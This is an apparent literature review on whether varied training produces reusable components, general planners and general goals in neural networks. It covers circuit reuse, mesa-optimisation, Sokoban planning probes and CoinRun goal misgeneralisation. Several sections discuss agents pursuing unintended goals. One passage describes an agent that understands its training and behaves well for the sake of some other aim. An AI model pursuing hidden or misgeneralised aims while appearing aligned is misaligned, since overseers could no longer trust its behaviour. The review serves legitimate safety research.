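Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did this with GPT2-Medium, a small model even then. In the first task, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then describes Robert giving a ring to someone, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. The researchers studied attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, by replacing individual heads' outputs with their outputs on a different prompt and measuring how much the prediction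 changed.

Both tasks used the same main steps. Some heads detected a repeated word, such as the second "Robert" or the second mention of an object. Other heads used this to guide a group of "mover" heads, which copied a word from the prompt into the answer. These guiding heads steered the mover heads away from one of the names in the name task and towards one of the objects in the colour task.

Of the 32 heads that were most important for either task, 25 were important for both. GPT2-Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share only about two. Not every pair of tasks overlaps this way. In the smaller GPT2 model, a task whose answer must be a larger number had essentially no overlap with the name task.

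The model did much better on the name task than on the colour task, despite using shared parts for both. It always favoured the right name but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The heads that control what the mover heads ignore were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act more as they did in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7%. Most of the parts were already usable for the colour task, and the errors came largely from the signals that guided them.

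Both tasks end with copying a word from the prompt, and this similarity may have made sharing easy, as similar outputs did in the multitask networks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a related difficulty in comparing symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task. Its interventions give evidence of partial reuse, but both versions require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or only handle the answer. The paper concludes from earlier work that circuits can be reused, but that researchers should not assume that they are or aren't in a new setting.

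Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic published in 2025 found features shared between inputs that look much less alike. Features are patterns of activity that stand for concepts, and some were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the detailed account of this work, reports that the model combines circuits specific to one language with circuits that work across languages. A smaller and weaker model had less of this cross-language circuitry.

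If networks shared parts only when they ran out of capacity, the smaller model should have shared more. The comparison therefore fits Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks combined familiar modules better. But it covers only two models, which may differ in training as well as size.

Anthropic's researchers also found that the model uses some of its addition circuitry in very different contexts. This looks like the shared adder that failed to form when Csordás and colleagues trained networks on two sums. But the adder is not a single procedure, and to add 36 and 59, the model relies partly on a rough estimate from numbers near 40 and 50. The same circuitry has been cited as evidence for the opposite view, that language models learn collections of local rules.

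### The fractured-representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues proposed that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when a network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, instead of reusing one mechanism, and entangled when mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal opposite, a "unified factored representation", has one mechanism for each regularity and can vary each independently.

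Their main evidence came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose the images they liked from a set of 15 and received mutated versions of them. A small neural network drew each image by turning the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. One picture therefore shows a network's response to all its possible inputs, and the activity of each hidden neuron can also be shown as a picture.

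The researchers took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and converted it into an ordinary layered network that computes the same thing. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the skull, using gradient descent from random weights, and it produced a practically identical image.

The networks were very different inside. The evolved one had symmetric patterns from the early layers onwards, and changing a single weight could open the mouth smoothly. The trained one represented the two sides as symmetric only at its output layer, and changing its weights distorted the skull. Looking at neurons one at a time could miss order that is spread across them, but the trained network still looked disorderly when Kumar and colleagues combined the neurons in other ways and changed weights in random directions.

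The trained network had only one context. Symmetry recurs throughout the skull, much as X XOR Y recurred in every generation of Kashtan and Alon's fixed-goal runs, but neither case produced a shared part. The evolved network's ancestors generated a succession of different images. Symmetry appeared early among them, before anything resembled a face, and later images built on it.

This history resembles a series of goals that share a subproblem, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Picbreeder's networks also grew gradually from simple beginnings, and people may have favoured symmetric images simply because they liked them. In earlier work, a similar evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets produced larger networks than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the absence of a fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

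Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They interpret this to mean that GPT-3 used separate mechanisms for the two sums. GPT-4 got such sums right, which might mean that its mechanisms had unified or that it had enough separate ones to cover every case.

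Merullo and colleagues' results are a reason not to read much into such errors. GPT2-Medium used mostly the same heads for names and colours, yet it was perfect at one task and failed half the time at the other. GPT-3 would also make its mistake if it had a single adder that received garbled input about animals. Looking inside a model is more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network kept track of the board partly through narrow rules about particular squares, whereas a player would apply one rule everywhere.

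A newer experiment tests more directly whether one mechanism serves two contexts. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x, whose graph is a symmetric V, and used a single weight to control the slope on both sides. They compared it with networks that had learned the same V from examples.

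They then repeatedly trained each network towards a different slope and back, using only the right half of the graph. The hand-built network preserved the left half much better. In a network with separate mechanisms, nothing makes the left half change to match the right, and entanglement can damage the left half. But a new slope too far from the old one could break the shared mechanism as well. Networks from Picbreeder also forgot less than trained copies. Lehman and Stanley helped propose the fractured-representation hypothesis, and these tasks are very small. Still, changing one context and checking whether the other changes to match is a good test for reuse in any network.

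### When training replaces a patchwork

Kumar and colleagues describe fracture, and in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* the philosopher David Freeborn gives three reasons why it might be the normal outcome. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, and a great many of these are patchworks of local solutions. Training makes small adjustments, so it usually reaches a patchwork before a rule that covers everything. Once the patchwork gives the right answers, the training objective does little to change it.

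Freeborn's conditionality thesis is that networks generally unify such patchworks only under sustained pressure towards simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights, and only when the problem contains a simple regularity that the network can represent. The way inputs are encoded may be a third condition.

The main example is grokking in modular arithmetic, where a network ends up with one procedure for all pairs of numbers. Freeborn contrasts this with language models, for which arithmetic is a small part of training. Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", including neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. Because the regularity is the same in both cases, Freeborn attributes the difference to the lack of pressure specific to arithmetic and to the way language models break numbers into pieces.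 But the two cases also differ in architecture, data and the share of training devoted to arithmetic, so the contrast doesn't isolate either cause.

Freeborn's longer paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), connects the thesis to Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis and to a dispute among philosophers. Prasetya argued that trained networks lack the small stock of reusable patterns that a unifying explanation needs. Erasmus and Brunet replied that something can be explanatory without being maximally unifying. Freeborn accepts that a typical network has no such stock, but holds that some networks find general structures.

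The thesis is more plausible as a tendency than as a strict requirement. Freeborn's account of modular arithmetic says that the network memorises indefinitely without weight decay, but grokking can happen without it, as Varma and colleagues also acknowledge. A defender can reply that gradient descent itself favours simple solutions to some extent, though this makes it harder to predict when the pressure is strong enough. Freeborn also argues that scale alone won't overcome fragmentation, because a larger patchwork is still fragmented. However, the language-independent circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku are some evidence that sharing can increase with scale, whatever the cause.

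The importance of pressure towards regularity has better experimental support. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. The main network had to solve its task while keeping that activity easy to reconstruct. This produced more regular internal patterns in networks that drew Picbreeder images. In a transformer learning division modulo 97, combining this method with weight decay led to a general solution in about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone.

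Training for fewer steps repeats the same problems fewer times. Changing the training objective can therefore reduce the repetition needed to form a general rule more than tenfold, without increasing the variety of problems. This result also shows that gradient descent doesn't have to produce the disorder in the skull network, a possibility that Kumar and colleagues had left open.

Freeborn's two conditions do not include recurrence, but recurrence affects how strongly they apply. The break-even formula suggests that the same pressure towards simplicity should favour a general rule more when the regularity appears in more cases. Without that pressure, extra cases may only add more patches.

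### Why broad training data does not give a count

Language models train on an enormous variety of text, and some of their parts serve several languages or tasks, but inspecting a finished model can't show how much of that variety was needed to produce the shared parts. The heads that copy names and colours may have formed from a few very common patterns, with less common uses added later. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, training on two suitable tasks prepared a network to learn a new one about as well as training on fourteen did. Nobody could have discovered that two were enough by inspecting only the networks trained on all fourteen.

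The number of uses researchers find for a component is also a poor estimate of the number a model needed to form it. English, French and Chinese are three contexts if each language counts as one, but the same concept appears in countless situations within each language. Researchers also choose which tasks to compare. Merullo and colleagues picked two they expected to need similar processes. That was a sensible way to test whether reuse occurs, but it can't show how common reuse is across everything a model does.

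Even a broad dataset may contain billions of sums about money but very few about a particular scientific problem. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be worst where examples are scarce, even in a model that has unified its treatment of common cases. They also suggest that learning order matters. A model trained on calculus before it has mastered arithmetic may develop separate arithmetic for calculus, and later training on both might not merge the two.

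Copies of a model saved during training could show when a part begins to serve a second context, but not what would have happened with less recurrence. To find that out, researchers would have to train several models of the same size on the same amount of text, varying whether an invented operation appears in one, two, four or more kinds of context while keeping its total number of examples constant. They would then disable the part responsible in one context and test the others to see how many kinds of context it takes for sharing to begin. Kumar and colleagues propose a smaller experiment of this kind, in which a single network learns to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually represents the symmetry only once.

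## The argument from varied training to general planning and general goals

The shared parts that researchers have found in language models, such as heads that copy a word or circuits that add two numbers, do narrow jobs. AI safety researchers are often more interested in a much broader component, a planner that can work towards almost any goal. Some argue that varied training produces such a planner.

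1. Training presents many different problems.
2. Training favours compact solutions, which take little information to specify.
3. One planner that accepts any goal is more compact than a separate routine for each problem.
4. Training can reach such a planner through small improvements.
5. So training on enough different problems produces a general planner.

The third premise is the break-even comparison applied to planning as the shared part, so whether it holds depends on the number of problems and the size of the planner. The fourth premise is easy to leave out, but the argument needs it because training may not find a planner even when one is the best solution.

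People often also conclude that the agent will have a general goal, meaning an aim it pursues across many contexts, including ones absent from training. That conclusion doesn't follow from the five steps above and needs its own argument.

### Dividing training between a planner and routines

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its best-known form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. They call a trained network that is an optimiser a "mesa-optimiser".

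Their simple model gives training a budget of optimisation power, P, which grows with the number of training steps. They measure it in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so ten bits pick out one policy in 1,024. The environment contains N kinds of instance, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can use its budget to tune a routine for each kind, or to build a general optimiser that contributes x bits by searching whenever it meets an instance. Building this optimiser costs f(x). The model assumes that training chooses

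x* = argmax [ (P − f(x))/N + x ],

which is the x that gives each instance the most optimisation power in total. Routines have to share what is left of the budget N ways, while the optimiser contributes its full x bits to every instance.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. Suppose P is 10,000 bits and f(x) = 500 + x², where the 500 bits are for the parts any search needs to be useful.

| Kinds of instance (N) | Bits per instance, routines only | Bits per instance, with the best optimiser |
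|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,901 |
| 20 | 500 | 480 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 97 |

With these invented numbers, the optimiser becomes worthwhile at 45 kinds of instance, where the best x jumps from 0 to 22.5. A larger P doesn't change this threshold, because it adds the same amount per instance to both arrangements. So in this model, more training on the same few kinds of instance doesn't help a planner form.

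The result depends on several assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. If instances can share routines, the same tuning covers more of them and the case for an optimiser weakens. N is also vague, since an environment can vary in its details while its main features stay the same. The model treats f as independent of N, on the grounds that an optimiser is much the same algorithm in any environment. x must have an upper limit because the network has limited computing power when it runs. The model also maximises the lowest performance across instances, whereas training that rewards average performance might keep routines for common instances and leave only rare ones to a planner.

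Each instance in this model needs a different policy, so only the task of finding a solution recurs. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Go and chess have far too many positions for a few rules to be enough, but the same method of looking ahead works in every position.

Hubinger and colleagues also make an argument from compression, which needs less variety in training. Suppose a network is trained to solve one very long maze, whose route has 5,000 junctions with two choices each. A list of the turns could take 5,000 bits, and a program that solves any maze might take fewer. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it could therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze.

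This would be a counterexample to the claim that reusable components form only when subproblems recur across contexts. A defender of the claim could reply that each junction poses the same subproblem, so subproblems recur often within the maze. But subproblems also recurred within one context for the fixed-goal circuits in Kashtan and Alon's experiment, and those circuits rarely became modular. The example therefore depends mostly on how strong the preference for short descriptions is.

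Hubinger and colleagues point out that a penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because it favours working out good responses during training over searching for them later. They also question whether training could produce an optimiser. Gradient descent and evolution mostly keep changes that help immediately, but a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps.

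### General-purpose search

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defends a broad definition of general-purpose search as any process that takes a goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. Some critics imagine search more narrowly, as listing complete plans and scoring each one, which would be far too slow for most real problems.

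Someone planning a trip to buy groceries, for instance, might have little time but many shops to choose from. It then makes sense to find a gap in the calendar first and choose a shop near the previous appointment. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a gap at the end of the day. Each of these constraints rules out a huge number of plans, so the planner doesn't have to consider them one by one.

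A process of this kind is retargetable, meaning that it can be applied to a new problem by changing only the goal. Retargeting is also useful within a single problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can call itself with new start and end points, looking for one route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. A routine that only finds routes to Seattle can't handle the first leg. Wentworth argues that this recursion favours a planner that accepts any goal over one with a fixed goal built in. Recursion also means that one task can require the same planning operation many times.

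Efficient planning needs heuristics, or rules of thumb that direct the search, and these seem to be specialised. Wentworth gives two reasons why they needn't prevent general planning. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide. For example, if a planner ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so it can start by exploring directions that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit.

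Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Finding a free slot first is a good rule for a busy person planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday, but a poor one for somebody with empty days. Wentworth attributes this to the constraints that goals in the same environment share, such as physical laws and limited time and money. The same subproblems also recur, so storing their solutions speeds up planning for many goals.

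If this is right, varying the goals and varying the environment should have different effects. Training on many goals in one environment would be enough for reusable heuristics to form, but those heuristics could fail in other environments. An agent that had to cope with many environments would benefit more from a way to generate new heuristics.

The definition may be too broad to support conclusions about what is inside an agent. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment that it seems to include matrix inversion, which finds the best answer to any of a large class of line-fitting problems without weighing alternatives. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that compare or evaluate proposals. Without such a restriction, evidence that an agent can plan for many goals is little help in establishing how it does so.

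### Small weights and short descriptions

In Wentworth's version of the second premise, training is more likely to find a solution that can be implemented in more ways. A solution that fixes fewer of a network's weights leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger share of all possible settings. If each weight had only ten possible values, a solution that fixed 20 fewer weights than another would have 10²⁰ times as many settings.

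Ivan Vendrov objected in a comment on Wentworth's essay that gradient descent with weight decay favours a small sum of squared weights, which is different from a short description. For instance, under the first goal in Kashtan and colleagues' matrix model, a penalty on squared weights favours the row (½, ½) over (1, 0), although (1, 0) needs only one connection.

Vendrov also doubted that large networks have many free weights. If they did, it should be possible to compress a model such as GPT-3 to between a tenth and a hundredth of its size. But Vendrov's impression in 2022 was that performance dropped sharply when models were compressed by more than a factor of about two.

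Another objection is that search takes computation. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation for each output, and whatever it uses to compare plans it can't use for better heuristics. A short but slow program may not fit within this limit. The limit is less strict for models that write out long chains of reasoning, because they apply the same weights at every step.

Vendrov accepted part of Wentworth's case, agreeing that general ways of generating heuristics were a strong reason to expect efficient forms of search. The essay made Vendrov substantially more inclined to expect such search in trained networks. Vendrov thought recursion would help mainly in recurrent networks, which can run the same component repeatedly, and less in transformers.

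Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be closely related after all. Training is more likely to end up in a broad region of weight settings that work about equally well than in a narrow one. According to Bushnaq's calculations for networks with more weights than they need, the region is broader when the network computes fewer independent features and when those features are smaller. A penalty on weights should limit how much information passes between parts of the network, which would tend to reduce the number of features.

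Bushnaq also questioned the inference from compression. In the matrix example, moving weight from one connection to the other leaves the output unchanged as long as the sum stays at 1. At (½, ½), half of the directions of change are therefore free, yet deleting either connection gives the wrong answer. A network can have many free directions but no weights that researchers could remove without changing its output.

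This answers the objection about GPT-3 better than the one about small weights. Bushnaq only summarised the mathematics and was not sure that the measure corresponded to description length. Even if it does, the argument still requires showing that a planner needs fewer or smaller features than the routines it would replace. Varma and colleagues made a similar comparison for modular addition, where the general rule prevailed only when memorising required larger weights. Whether a planner has the same advantage probably depends on the tasks, since a planner also has to represent the goal, the situation and the plans it is considering.

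### Problems that never come back

Thane Ruthenis added a point that Wentworth agreed was missing from the essay. Agents in the real world often face new situations, so they can't have memorised a good response. If failure is fatal, selection favours general problem-solving even without any preference for compact solutions. This pressure is stronger when whole environments are new, and Ruthenis suspects that is how human intelligence arose.

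Problems that occur only once challenge the idea that general components come from repetition. But selection can act only on problems that organisms have already faced. A single new problem may kill the organisms that can't solve it, but the survivors may have either a general ability or one lucky trait. A long series of new problems can favour a general ability if the same way of finding solutions works for many of them. The method then recurs, as in Hubinger and colleagues' model. If successive problems had nothing in common, a general method wouldn't help, and switching between unrelated goals produced no modules in Kashtan and Alon's circuits.

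Ruthenis noted that machine learning already does something similar when it avoids repeating training examples. New examples are not enough, however, if the network can store something else that repeats, such as the underlying tasks. Raventós and colleagues' networks received freshly drawn examples in every sequence, but with 64 underlying tasks they still behaved as if they had memorised the tasks.

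In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis describes how a planner might develop gradually, which would help with the problem of reachability. At first, an agent plays simple video games by fixed rules, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If jump height varies between levels, the agent can measure it and adjust its rules in a known way. Later levels combine abilities. For example, jumping might also fire a shot, which is useful near enemies but harmful near fragile vases.

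Twenty such features, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations, too many to store a response for each. Ruthenis argues that the agent then has to revise its own rules during play, which requires some standard for judging them. This ability could develop in stages, each useful before the next exists. The agent might first experiment, later try out actions in an internal model of the level to avoid dangerous mistakes, and eventually use that model to plan.

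Ruthenis calls the story highly speculative, and its central step is doubtful. An agent can handle a vast number of combinations without an internal goal if it can combine parts that already work, as Schug and colleagues' networks did. Their theory doesn't require the network to search for solutions as it runs. The step is more plausible when parts interact in ways that simply combining them doesn't cover, as with the jump that also shoots.

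### What competence at many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) works out what any competent agent must contain, regardless of which solutions training tends to produce. Its theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state completely, receives a goal, and follows a deterministic policy.

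A goal can have several steps, and its depth, n, is the number of steps. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance, over all goals up to that depth. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂, with an error of at most

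|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The estimates for all states and actions together form a world model, which is enough to simulate the environment.

The method gives the agent goals that include a bet. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. An observer asks the agent to pull it 100 times, after first stepping left to bet on at most k openings or right to bet on more than k. An ideal agent steps right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards. From where the choice changes, the observer can infer that the door opens about 70 times in 100, without asking the agent for a probability or watching the lever.

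Such a goal has a depth of 201, one for the opening step and two for each pull. The error is at most about 0.05 with a failure rate of 10%, and at most 0.065 with a failure rate of 50%. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves this limit. The limit is much less informative about rare events. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the error could be slightly larger than that probability.

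Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at all goals with only immediate consequences while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. So the theorem depends on long goals as well as many goals.

The number of goals is a poor guide to how varied they have to be. The proof uses about as many bets for each probability as there are steps, and all of them follow one template. The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent at these goals. It doesn't specify how the agent became competent or give a minimum number of training tasks.

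The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent has a planner. Richens and colleagues say the result concerns information encoded in the policy, not how the agent uses it. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. The compactness argument is still needed to explain why an agent would have one world model and one planner that uses it, rather than many separate responses.

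*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. For random policies, the failure rate has to be below one half. The paper also simplified the goals. An astronomical number of different sequences count as success for a bet on at most 70 openings in 100 pulls, while its proof requires only goals that combine two sequences.

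Nayebi replaced the requirement of limited failure on every goal with a limit on average regret. This is more realistic, because an agent may be good at most goals and very bad at a few. The resulting bound on the average error includes a term at least as large as the average regret, and using deeper goals doesn't remove that term. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

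An agent needs more knowledge to handle varied environments than to handle varied goals. Suppose a machine's temperature and its warning light always change together. An agent can plan for any goal in this environment by predicting both, without knowing which causes the other. If someone might replace the bulb or cool the machine by hand, the agent does need to know. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that agents able to adapt to enough changes of this sort must have learned a causal model. A single count of contexts that combines new goals with new environments would not show that the new environments require more knowledge.

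### From a general planner to a general goal

The agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem receives its goal from outside, as a route finder receives a destination. Its competence shows what it knows about the environment, but not what goal it would pursue without being given one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that has to work out from its own experience which task it faces, so its memory has to contain that information. But the agent's success still depends on a task that somebody else defined.

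Having a general planner therefore doesn't determine which goal an agent pursues. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent might learn to head for doors or for red things, and both aims produce the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to head for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended aim.

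Even a million more mazes with red doors would fit both aims equally well, whether reaching doors or reaching red things, but a few blue doors would separate them. New maze layouts encourage general route-finding, but only separating doors from redness provides evidence about the aim, so the planner and the goal can depend on different kinds of variety.

Even with such variety, the agent might not end up with one aim. According to shard theory, training produces many separate drives, called shards, which become active in particular situations. For example, people tend to care more about someone they can see than about strangers far away. Such an agent might still have a powerful general planner. It would use the planner to pursue one local aim while one drive was active, and a different aim when another drive became active, so the planner would be a reusable component even though the agent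 had no general goal.

On the opposing view, sufficiently varied training gives an agent a single fixed aim that controls everything else it does. Forum discussions call such an agent a "wrapper-mind", because the aim surrounds all its other abilities and determines how it uses them. Ruthenis's story in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* ends with an agent of this kind. In it, planning starts as a minor aid to built-in rules, but it copes better with new situations and gradually takes over from them.

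A more general argument for this view starts with drives that only correlate with reward. Each will fail in some environment, and training will correct the drive if it includes that environment. When there are too many environments for the agent to store a suitable drive for each, it has to generate new heuristics as it goes. Those heuristics will be reliable only if the process that generates them aims at what the training rewards, or at something very close to it. Other aims use resources, so training should remove them too. Defenders of the argument accept that real training may stop at an imperfect substitute for the intended goal.

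Critics think the argument risks being circular, because if an agent trained in many environments fails to develop a single aim, a defender can always say that the environments were not varied enough. Even if a single aim is a stable end point, training might not reach it, since an agent whose various drives lead to good behaviour in every training environment might also need no further correction. And an agent that already understood its training could behave well for the sake of some other aim. Further variety would then improve its knowledge of the intended goal without changing what it pursued.

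Sceptics usually cite humans, who can plan across very different areas of life, yet whose goals change over the years. People often welcome the change, and their planning ability seems to work with whatever goal they have at the time. This is good evidence that general planning doesn't require a fixed goal, though other training processes might still produce one. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to protect it, but that doesn't explain how the agent would acquire the goal.

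The compactness argument is also weaker for goals than for planners. An agent that learns many games could store the single goal "win", but winning at Go and winning at a shooting game have no concrete outcome in common, so the agent would have to work out what counts as winning in each game. Storing separate goals, such as "surround territory" and "hit the other team", could take less space and computation. A general goal becomes more efficient when there are many games and the agent can easily derive each game's aim from it. With either kind of goal, the agent may have to learn by trial and error what counts as winning in a completely unfamiliar game.

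It can be hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an agent has one goal or many. Animals eat, drink, rest and care for their young, and because all of these usually help spread their genes, an observer could say that spreading their genes is their single goal. The difference would show if an animal could understand that cloning itself would spread its genes much faster. An animal with that single goal would immediately want to clone itself, while one with separate drives for food, rest and offspring would have no particular reason to change its behaviour.

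## Experiments on planning and goals in agents trained in varied environments

Researchers have tested parts of this argument on small agents that play puzzles and simple video games. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. Because a program can generate the levels, experimenters can choose how many different levels an agent trains on and how they differ.

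### Sokoban with fewer levels

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Some pushes can't be undone and make the level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks with no built-in planning method or explicit model of the game. Their main network had three recurrent layers and ran them three times before each move. After a billion training steps on 900,000 levels, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen.

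They also trained on only 10,000 or 1,000 levels, and compared the main network with a smaller one that ran a single layer once per move. With 10,000 levels, the main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. The main network had about a sixth more weights but did three times as much computation. Its repeated passes may have made a general method easier to learn, so the number of levels needed depends on the network here too.

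Networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of even their training levels than networks trained on 900,000. Guez and colleagues think a large set helps because it contains easier levels that prepare the agent for harder ones. Repeating each level more often did not make up for having fewer levels. An attempt lasts at most 120 steps, so a run of a billion steps contains at least 8.3 million attempts. That is at least nine attempts per level with 900,000 levels and more than 8,000 with 1,000.

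Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. In one test, they made a trained agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute. Waiting raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A network that only reacted to the board should gain nothing from waiting, but the test doesn't show what the network computes during that time.

Far fewer examples can be enough in other planning problems. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reduced the number of training examples for each problem size from 500 to 5. In BlocksWorld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the transformer made no mistakes with more than about 100 examples per size, and only a few with 30. With 5, it solved few of the larger problems. In a puzzle about reversing parts of a stack of pancakes, it failed most tests of every size when trained on 5 examples per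 size. These results measure success at solving problems, so they don't establish how many examples it takes for a planner to form inside the network.

### Finding the plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a Sokoban agent with the same design as Guez and colleagues' main network. They used probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own path.

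Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a solution by itself, and the same kind of probe did far worse when it was given the raw board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several of these routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced some that were blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving.

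To test whether the routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. They edited the network's memory, adding the pattern for "never step here" along the short way and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long way. The agent then took the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed. Random patterns of similar size worked about 30% of the time. Similar changes to the routes for boxes worked in 56% to 81% of levels, against 4% to 32% for random patterns.

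This is good evidence of a reusable component, because the same encoding of routes serves every level, including some with more boxes than in training. It also supports the premise that small improvements can lead to a planner, at least in this game. The planner handles new layouts and target positions, but the goal is always to put boxes on targets. Nobody has shown that it would work for a different kind of goal, such as blocking a doorway with a box, so it is much narrower than general-purpose search. The network's design also helps, since each square of the board has its own place in memory for part of a plan.

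*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of waiting before acting, a sign of planning, emerged within the first 70 million steps of training. If attempts lasted 80 steps on average, the agent had made about 875,000 of them by then, roughly one for each of the 900,000 levels in the set. So a planner probably doesn't need repeated attempts at the same levels. The rules of the game and the problem of finding routes recur in every new level, and that repetition may be enough.

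It is unknown whether a planner needs anything like 900,000 levels to form. Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels but didn't look for a planner, while Bush and colleagues looked for one in an agent trained on the full set. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which describes the planning mechanism of a similar network in more detail, also used 900,000 levels. Nobody seems to have both varied the number of levels and looked for a planner.

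The missing experiment would train agents on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 levels, then apply the probes and memory changes to each agent. It would have to compare agents that succeed equally often on their training levels. Otherwise, an agent trained on 1,000 levels might lack a planner only because it had learned so little of the game.

### A coin that is always in the same place

Goals are easier to study this way, because an experimenter can put two possible goals in different places and see which one the agent goes to. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still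 avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

The agent had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. The number of steps measures repetition, and the number of levels measures the variety of contexts. As with the doors that were always red, neither number shows whether the agent learned to reach the coin or the end of the level, because no training level distinguished the two aims.

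Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Moving it in 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved the goal the agent learned, which widely varied layouts alone had not done. Moving it more often helped further.

The variety of layouts even contributed to the problem, because an agent must be able to handle new levels before it can pursue the wrong goal in them. An agent trained on very few levels tends to memorise a sequence of moves, which fails as soon as anything changes.

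Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or is simply incompetent. They compare how well its behaviour is explained by pursuit of some goal and by simple fixed reactions. If the agent earns little reward and the goal explanation fits better, it has misgeneralised its goal. They tested this on paths they had generated themselves on a grid. The probability of a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to a place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

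Success rates alone can be misleading, because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level got the coin in 59.13% of levels when it was moved elsewhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept running after passing it.

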